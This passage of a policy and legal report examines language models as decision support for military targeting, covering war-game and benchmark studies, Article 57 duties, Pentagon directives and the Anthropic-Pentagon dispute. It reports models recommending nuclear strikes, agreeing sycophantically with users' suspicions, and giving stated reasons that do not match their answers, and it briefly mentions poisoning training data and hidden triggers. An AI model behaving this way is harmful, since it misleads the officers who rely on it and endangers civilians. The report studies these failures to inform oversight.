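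In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be sound strategy, since the two countries are in different positions, but this can't explain the disagreement between identical runs.

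Gemini gave the most consistent advice, with the same answer five times on 72 percent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Engineers can make a model more consistent by reducing the randomness in how it picks words, but it may then repeat a bad answer every time.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But targeting cells also work to deadlines, and a test without them could understate how likely a model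 is to escalate in use.

Two studies reached different results on how stable language models' decisions are. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) placed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 in a war game with eight countries. Several changes to the instructions, each tested in ten simulations, mostly made no significant difference. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that models changed their recommendations in a crisis when the researchers reworded the question or asked it again. Both results can hold, because an average over ten simulations may barely move while the individual answers, which are what an officer receives, vary widely.

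### Summaries with invented or missing facts

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 reports that language models wrote about five natural disasters with 121 reports by humanitarian organizations. The models worked from samples of up to 400 social-media posts a day. Other language models then checked each report for 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, access and funding.

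One judge scored the best group of machine reports on Cyclone Idai 0.827 for completeness and the professional human reports 0.821. The other three judges scored the human reports higher. The machine reports still looked about as complete as the human ones, but across three of the disasters the machine reports reproduced only 5 to 11 percent of the figures that officials published the same day.

The main reason was that most official figures were never in the posts, not that the model invented numbers. Between 85 and 90 percent of the numbers in the machine reports also appeared in the posts, and when Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, 24 were genuine. A better model would not have helped, just as it cannot help when the search step misses a report that belongs in a target folder.

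In all 12 comparisons Kumar made, the machine reports also gave their date and issuing authority less often than the human ones. This omission could be the most dangerous gap in a target folder, since the Minab strike began with an outdated record. Automatic quality scores would help little in finding it, since one common measure, which compares a report's meaning with that of a human version, tended to fall as reports became more complete.

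Tests on cyber intelligence provide clearer examples of false statements. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a model mistook a software revision label in its source for the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The equivalent in targeting would be copying a bus depot's coordinates correctly but entering them as the workshop's. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists another type of failure, where a model repeats a claim that its source has since corrected.

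Language models have done better on simpler tasks. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's Copilot summarized a handbook and a mission report well, although its answers in other conversations changed for no apparent reason. A finished intelligence product has to meet a higher standard, with every claim traceable, confidence calibrated and conflicts between sources visible. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, none of the studies it covers shows a language model fully meeting this standard.

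### One correct answer and sixteen

Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four variants right four times each, which is 16 correct answers in a row.

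| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries | All 16 tries, visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

The top five models answered an average of about 97 percent of questions correctly on a single try and 86 percent correctly on all 16 tries. If their errors were random, they would have answered only about 61 percent correctly on all 16, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. An officer who asks the model again may expose an unstable answer, but would get the same mistake on those questions.

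Asking a different model also has limits, because different models can fail the same items. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another visual test, all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent), and partly hidden objects were a recurring difficulty. Analysts of drone footage routinely need to answer questions that depend on these skills, such as whether a truck turned into a workshop or the clinic next door, and how many people are standing under an awning. These questions come up thousands of times in a campaign, from slightly different angles, so a single-try score of 97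 percent still means about 30 errors in every 1,000 images.

Giving the model more time to reason helps little on visual questions. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score by only 3 points on these, compared with 42 on mathematical and symbolic questions, presumably because the model still reasons from the same misread picture.

These results don't give an error rate for military imagery. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, and they allowed no outside software. Armed forces also use image detectors trained for the task. Progress has been fast, too. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles, while people averaged 96 percent, but all six models already have successors.

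### Four failures in a target file

An approving officer sees only one file, without these statistics. Each failure in the invented files below is hard to spot from the page alone.

The first is an answer that changes with the wording. Two analysts ask about the same workshop on the same evidence, one about "the workshop" and the other about "the suspected repair site":

> File 1. Possible launch rail on a truck. Function of building unconfirmed. Recommendation: continue surveillance.

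> File 2. Possible launch rail on a truck. Activity consistent with missile repair. Recommendation: nominate as target.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that the language used can greatly change a model's advice. Nine models advised a fictional country on whether to launch a nuclear strike at an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. In an evenly balanced scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. In another scenario, where its side was already winning, telling it to write its analysis in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, even though the prompt was already in English. The effect depends on the model, since five of the others recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. Touchent also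 deliberately left all moral considerations out of the prompt, whereas a military system might include them.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy:

> Function: missile repair. Confidence: 90 percent. Basis: one intercepted call, machine-translated from Arabic.

A model is calibrated if it is right about 90 percent of the time when it states 90 percent confidence. Suppose it identifies 100 buildings as missile repair sites, each with 90 percent confidence, and is right about 70 of them. It is overconfident by 20 points, and a commander who accepts only files above 80 percent will accept all 30 errors. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) measures how overconfidence changes with language by subtracting the change in accuracy from the change in confidence. Eight of the models it tested were 3 to 5 points less accurate in Arabic than in English. This does little harm if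 confidence drops by the same amount, but if it drops less, the commander gets more errors with no warning.

The doubt a model expresses in its answer is also an unreliable sign of error. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of their wrong answers, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. The researchers did not count how often correct answers contained doubt, so even the doubt from Anthropic's models may not help a reader tell wrong answers from correct ones.

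The third failure is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with what the user already suspects. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

> Task: list indications that the workshop supports the missile force. Findings: guarded gate, night deliveries, possible launch rail.

Every finding is true, but the model left out the town's contract for bus repairs, which it also had, and nobody asked for evidence that the building was civilian. The military benchmarks do not measure this tendency directly. The closest evidence comes from Kelly and colleagues, who found that in 8 percent of wrong answers the model had accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question they had altered. An officer can easily reduce the risk by asking for the best case that the building is civilian, ideally before mentioning any suspicion.

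Finally, the reasons may not describe how the answer arose:

> Recommendation: nominate. Reasons: the site is guarded, receives deliveries at night and lies near a known launch area.

A model's stated reasons can leave out something that affected its answer. If the workshop drops from first to fourth place when someone reverses the order of the candidates, its position in the list helped to put it first, but no reader could learn that from the reasons. In Touchent's experiment, Claude argued in English that launching removed all remaining risk, and in Japanese that nothing justified the moral cost. Both arguments read well, but the decision changed with the language. Reasons can also conflict with the answer they accompany. Kelly and colleagues found that in 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model had worked out the correct result and then written a different one. In one turn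 of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and also threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

Stated reasons still have some value. In Touchent's already-winning scenario, Claude recommended launching in 8 percent of runs when its English analysis used moral terms and in 65 percent when it did not. Touchent notes that this comparison cannot establish a cause. For an officer, a stated reason is useful because it provides something to check, such as whether the deliveries really come at night.

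### The argument over commercial models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial general-purpose models pose particular dangers in military intelligence and targeting. Developers train them on enormous amounts of web data, including personal information about civilians. That information can help a military user identify and locate people, and an adversary may be able to extract it from the model.

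They also describe new routes of attack. An enemy could plant text on websites that developers will later use for training, hide a trigger that changes the model's behavior, or write an input that gets around its safeguards. The people who label data and rate answers could also introduce flaws, on purpose or by accident. Military and safety-critical systems normally require a documented history of every component, known as traceability, but commercial models do not have one for their data or labor.

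Khlaaf and colleagues consider models built only for military use as an alternative, but warn that these would still be inaccurate. Since both kinds of model share that problem, the case against *commercial* models in particular rests on security, traceability and personal data. The traceability argument seems the strongest, because a classified network can stop an adversary from querying the model but cannot remove a flaw that someone planted before the model arrived. However, the attacks they cite come from research on models in general, and none is an attack on a working targeting system. Their statement that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is also harder to defend now, given the formally verified mathematics that Kelly and colleagues mention. Commercial models also have the advantage that outsiders can test them, and every result in this section depends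 on that access.

The opposing argument is that people also make mistakes, and a model could catch some of them. It can read every report on a workshop in a few minutes, including routine ones about buses. It can also check different spellings of a name against a no-strike list, or look for a school's website. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that systems built on language models combine noisy and incomplete battlefield data better than older software does. Its example, a system that recalls an earlier ambush when a similar radar pattern appears, is hypothetical.

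Kelly and colleagues found that individual people correctly answered 91 percent of the original questions in the final test, a lower share than the best models achieved on the full set. More importantly, people and models erred on different kinds of questions. On the wider pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks, the reverse of the models' order on the final questions. A model that checks the documents and a person who checks the footage could therefore catch more errors together than two people or two models. Li and colleagues report that having models reason step by step before answering effectively guarded against unintended legal violations.

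Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that a model used only to raise objections flags 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones. Analysts could check the 150 flagged files against the original evidence in 25 hours, at ten minutes each. If they caught 90 percent of the errors in those files, they would remove 54 wrong targets. Checking all 1,000 files equally well would remove 90 but take about 167 hours. The model would help less if reviewers treated the other 850 files as cleared, or if it used the same faulty record as the software that proposed the target.

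These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. None of these studies counts the protected sites a model finds on real target lists or compares civilian harm with and without a model. The evidence of danger is also indirect, because a test menu that includes "refugee camp" differs from a real target folder.

### Classified versions

A military model may differ from the public one in its training, instructions, documents and connected software. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for planning military operations. Jensen and colleagues say any such configuration may behave differently and needs its own evaluation. Training on legal manuals might improve legal compliance, while removing a model's refusals to discuss attacks might weaken other restraints. Drinkall thinks it plausible that harmful tendencies would survive retraining,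 because developers find it hard to make a model unlearn them.

Some findings should carry over to systems in use better than others. The missing figures in Kumar's study depended on the model's input, so a classified system with poor retrieval would have the same problem. Rates of nuclear escalation in a board game probably carry over least. Even an unmodified model may act differently outside a test, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports a result of that kind in its title.

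A government could learn much more from its own closed cases. Its staff could take a few hundred past targets whose true function later became clear, write four differently worded versions of each file, and run the deployed system on every version several times. They would then know how often the system was wrong, how often its stated confidence was justified, and what share of its recommendations stayed the same when the wording changed. They could publish those percentages without identifying any targets.

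## Rules that cover decision support without calling it a weapon

A force that uses a language model to propose targets must follow the ordinary law of war, its own government's policies and, up to a point, the terms of the company that supplied the model. Most of these rules apply whether or not the software falls under paragraph 25. However, no treaty requires a government to test its targeting software on old cases.

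### What Article 57 asks of whoever approves the target

Under Article 57 of the 1977 protocol, anyone planning an attack or deciding on one must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Sari notes that the duty is also part of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

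The duty concerns the particular person or object under attack. Mobile rocket launchers, Sari's example, are lawful targets as a class, but that doesn't establish whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Sari's analysis, written for autonomous weapons, divides verification into four elements, which the table applies to the vehicle workshop.

| Element | What a language model can do | What a person should still do |
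|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Search and translate reports, and find the bus-repair contract | Decide what is missing and order another drone flight |
| Judging its reliability | Date each source and point out that two reports rest on one phone call | Open the originals and decide how far to trust them |
| Legal characterization | Set out the evidence for and against military use | Decide whether this building is a military objective |
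| Singling out the target | Compare the coordinates in different files | Confirm just before the attack that this is the building in the folder |

The last column is partly contested. According to Sari, the ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks but holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, because a target's status depends on context and values. Sari replies that Article 57 specifies who bears the duty but does not limit which tools they may use, and that nobody can cleanly separate the technical parts from the legal ones. Sari thinks a machine could even perform all four elements if it verified targets reliably enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians.

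Sari's main objection to the ICRC is that when someone launches an autonomous weapon, there is no specific target yet for a person to assess. This doesn't apply to decision support, where the officer has an address on the screen. The two positions are also close in practice, because Sari adds that if people can feasibly do part of the check, and would do it more reliably than the machine, "everything feasible" includes having them do it.

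In set-up C, an officer approves the workshop within seconds of reading the model's paragraph. The drone footage is available, the building won't move, and the aircrew still needs a mission plan, so watching five minutes of video is feasible in any ordinary sense. Unless someone else in the chain looks at the evidence, the attack probably breaches Article 57, even though the system probably falls outside paragraph 25.

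When software proposes 1,000 targets a day, a force may not have five minutes for each one. Lack of time is a weak defence for a deliberate attack on a building, but a stronger one for an attack on a launcher that is about to fire. Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and Sari lists scarce reconnaissance aircraft and risk to one's own troops among the legitimate considerations. But the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system. A force that buys software to multiply its targets but doesn't add reviewers has created much of the shortage itself.

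States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the United States asks for an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Attacking a person on a list that is 90 percent accurate would meet Norway's standard of certainty. But the attacker must also have made every feasible effort to check, so the list's overall accuracy does not excuse failing to review that person's file. Sari rejects any fixed threshold and thinks the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk that a misidentification would create.

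Some of the practices described in the Gaza testimony appear to fall short of these standards. Under the American manual, being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack, so a check that confirmed only a target's sex added very little to the software's rating. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" before an attack on a civilian accused of taking part in the fighting. The 20-second routine one officer described is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

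The duty also continues until the attack. The British manual tells staff to review target lists constantly, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals say that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. At Minab, where the record was about ten years out of date, the listing alone could not have met that standard.

Because the law requires effort, not a particular result, a force that checked everything it reasonably could and still hit a school has not breached this particular rule, while one that hit a real missile workshop without checking anything has. This may eventually become an argument for using language models, because a force that has a model able to find a school's website in a few seconds will struggle to explain why it didn't use it to check.

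### Weapon reviews and a model that keeps changing

Article 36 of the same protocol applies before anyone has a target. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

This may not cover a program that drafts target folders. Sari treats autonomous weapons as weapons in law because they apply force directly, while decision-support systems only inform a decision. By that reasoning, a chatbot that summarizes reports needs no review. But the term "method of warfare" is broader. An army that lets software nominate hundreds of people a day, and attacks most of them, has arguably changed its method of fighting even if its bombs are the same. The case for a review is strongest for the direct link in set-up D, because the model is then close to being part of the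 weapon's control equipment. A state can avoid the question by choosing to review all of its targeting software.

A reviewer would rarely conclude that a language model is unlawful in itself. The more useful outcome is a set of conditions, for example that staff may use it to search and translate but not to rank people. But the system may be different a month later, because the supplier can replace the model, and the army's own engineers can change its instructions, the documents it searches or the functions it can call. Any of these changes may alter which buildings it proposes as targets.

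Repeating the whole review after every change would be impractical, so the reviewer could keep a fixed set of past cases and rerun them. The set has to be fairly large. Suppose the old version is wrong on 5 percent of 400 cases and the new one on 7 percent of another 400. The difference of 2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the reviewer could not tell whether the update had increased the error rate. Running both versions on the same cases gives a more precise comparison and takes little extra work. It would still miss any effect on the people who read the output, who may check it less carefully as the model improves.

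### The Pentagon's procedures

Directive 3000.09, the American directive on autonomy in weapons, contains the most detailed public procedure of this kind. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) goes through the current text line by line. Scharre led the group that drafted the original in 2012.

A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. They check, among other things, that:

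- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
- the weapon finishes its attack within a set time and area, or else stops or asks for further input;
- the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts;
- lawyers have completed a review.

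An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Someone also has to monitor changes in its data and use after fielding. These requirements would suit a frequently updated language model.

But the directive applies only to weapon systems, so it excludes A, B and almost certainly C. In D, the weapon is exempt from the senior review only if the Pentagon does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, though testing requirements still apply. In cases of urgent military need, any one of the approving officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, whereas the 2012 text seemed to require all of them to ask.

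The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader and cover decision support. One of them requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. A general-purpose model fits this requirement poorly because its appeal is that staff can give it a new task by typing a sentence. To meet the principle, the Pentagon would have to approve tasks one by one.

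American policy moved quickly in 2026, mostly towards wider use of AI. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April that gives AI a larger role in designating targets. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The steps above come from the 2023 version of the directive, so an update may change any of them.

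A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a revision that compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop reports that he also asked what would protect against the risks of acting on targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. That is a sensible question to raise about a directive on weapons, since there may be no equivalent document for the software.

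*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that could fill part of the gap. The bill, which a Senate committee finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law, require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and create a register of failures and near misses. It covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might reach targeting software, although requirements such as fail-safes for manual control make more sense for a drone than for software. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. The testing office that would enforce much of the Senate bill also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

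Other countries' rules cover decision support mainly through their law-of-war manuals, which bind the approving officer regardless of the software used. The most useful example in Sari's survey is Denmark's manual, which calls for several types of intelligence on a target, preferably independent of one another. Model summaries of a single intercepted call would not meet that standard, no matter how many there were.

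### Resolutions and declarations

Internationally, decision support appears mostly in non-binding texts. Besides the CCW expert group, SIPRI describes an American declaration and two diplomatic tracks up to late 2024, one in the General Assembly and one at a series of summits.

| Text or forum | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023 and 2024 | Ask the Secretary-General to collect states' views, then to arrange consultations | Recommendations only |
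| Resolution on responsible military AI, 2024 | Addresses military AI more broadly than weapons | A recommendation; China abstained in committee |
| Summits on responsible military AI (REAIM), 2023 and 2024 | Bring governments and others together | None; the forum cannot make law |
| US Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Invites like-minded states to join voluntary initiatives | Political commitment |

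Of these texts, the American declaration comes closest to addressing nominal approval, because it calls for states to train the people who use military AI to guard against automation bias. It is a political commitment and does not legally bind states. Such texts can still matter if a defence ministry copies them into its own orders, which bind its officers.

In August, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty on autonomous weapons should contain. The ICRC's most relevant advice for decision support is the principle Sari disputes, that people must make the legal determinations themselves. Sari also quotes the ICRC's standard that the information behind those decisions must be "timely and up to date", which would require staff to collect and analyse it right up to the launch of the attack. Together, the principle and the standard would rule out a quick approval based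 on an old record, but they don't specify how long a review should take or what material the officer must open.

### Company terms and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can impose limits that no government has agreed to. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company loosened its terms for national-security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion.

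In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The war on Iran began the day after the deadline, while Claude was still running inside Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

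The litigation has split in two because the Pentagon relied on two legal designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found one unlawful. *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that she called it arbitrary and retaliation against protected speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.

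Neither side was arguing about the use that raises the hardest questions here. Anthropic's ban applies to weapons that attack without a person. Amodei said after Minab that the company's policies require a human to make the final decision. An officer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds meets that requirement, so the ban would cover set-up F but not set-up C.

The veto arrangement in E is less clear. The Pentagon's directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, but Press Rundown describes Anthropic's demand as a ban on *fully* autonomous weapons, which may not cover supervised ones. OpenAI's ban on using its products to harm people sounds much stricter, but it is so broad that a targeting officer would struggle to tell which tasks it forbids, especially as the company also accepts national-security work.

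The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis, because elected governments and legislatures should set the limits on a country's armed forces and commanders need to know that a tool will keep working. Yet "any lawful use" leaves only the law as a limit, and the directive on autonomous weapons is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A contract term can therefore add protection for as long as the customer accepts it.

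A supplier's terms are difficult to enforce, however. Anthropic has said it does not know exactly how the military used its models, so it could hardly detect a breach on a classified network. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has already deployed, which removes the most direct sanction. A government that dislikes one supplier's terms can also turn to another supplier.

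### Three proposals

The first option is to widen the CCW instrument. SIPRI reports that some participants think decision support already falls within the expert group's mandate, which refers to emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons. Ekelhof's proposal to discuss autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons would also broaden the scope. SIPRI warns that adding decision support could reopen the characterization, a single sentence the group has worked on for years, and force the group to start over.

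Supporters could reply that negotiators can leave paragraph 25 alone and add a short paragraph on human review of machine-proposed targets. That would solve the drafting problem, but the political problem would remain because the group still works by consensus, and the November conference could not even agree to negotiate a treaty on weapons. The General Assembly can act by a two-thirds majority, but SIPRI doubts that an agreement without the large military powers would achieve much.

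Separate rules for decision support would avoid that negotiation. The Senate committee's bill is a partial national version of such rules, and the political declarations are a voluntary international one. Deciding which software the rules cover is difficult, because people can also use a spreadsheet to narrow a list of buildings.

A rule could cover any program whose output presents a particular person or object to someone who can approve an attack. It would apply to a model that sends five addresses to a commander, but not to a query that returns 200 buildings with wide doors. Armed forces might then describe their output as "points of interest", the phrase American reporting has used for Claude's role, so the test would have to depend on where the output goes, not on its label. This seems workable inside one country, but between countries nobody could verify compliance without access to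 secret files.

Russia argues for relying on existing law, and France's delegate said the ordinary law of war applies when a person does the targeting. Existing law has the large advantage of already being binding. Article 57 also applies to new software without amendment, and it fairly clearly prohibits the worst version of set-up C.

The standard of feasibility is flexible, so a commander can say that more checking was impossible that day, and outsiders cannot dispute this because the records are secret. Defenders of this approach can reply that courts do examine such claims. In the *Strugar* case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence that the specific targets were military and found none, but its judgment came in 2005, more than 13 years after the shelling. Existing law is probably adequate as a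 standard, but it is much weaker as a way of finding out during a war whether anyone is meeting that standard.

Whichever route states take, the detailed requirements would be much the same. Several already exist in some form, though often only for weapons.

| Requirement | Existing example | How staff could meet it only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the original footage and reports | Directive 3000.09 asks for auditable data sources in weapons | Nobody opens them |
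| Independent types of evidence | Danish manual | Two reports come from the same call |
| Fresh checks of old records | British manual's constant review of lists | Staff click past the alerts |
| Minimum review time, or a limit on targets per hour | None in the texts above | The file stays open while the officer does something else |
| Logs of the system's output and the reviewer's actions | Senate bill, for target-selection data and logic | Nobody reads them |
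| Audits of how many wrong targets reviewers reject | None in the texts above | The planted errors are easy to spot |
| New tests after an update | Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons | Engineers call every change minor |
| A register of errors and near misses | Senate bill | Nobody looks for errors after the strike |

Minimum review time is the easiest of these to write into an order, but perhaps the least valuable alone, because people in the experiments who had only the machine's account caught few of its errors. Giving reviewers access to the evidence should come first, with enough time to use it.

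Rules on logging need careful wording when they cover language models. A rule that requires records of the system's "logic" might produce only the model's stated reasons, which may not describe how it reached its answer. It would be better to save the exact input, the retrieved passages, the model version and its settings, so that an investigator can run the same request again. Even if each of 1,000 daily proposals drew on 100,000 words of reports, a day's text would take up less than a gigabyte, so lack of storage doesn't justify failing to keep it. Images and video would need far more space.

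Audits would require the most from a commander, because they measure the reviewers as well as the software. Someone outside the targeting cell would also have to plant the errors, stop any that the reviewers miss, and report the results, preferably to an office that isn't judged by the number of targets struck.
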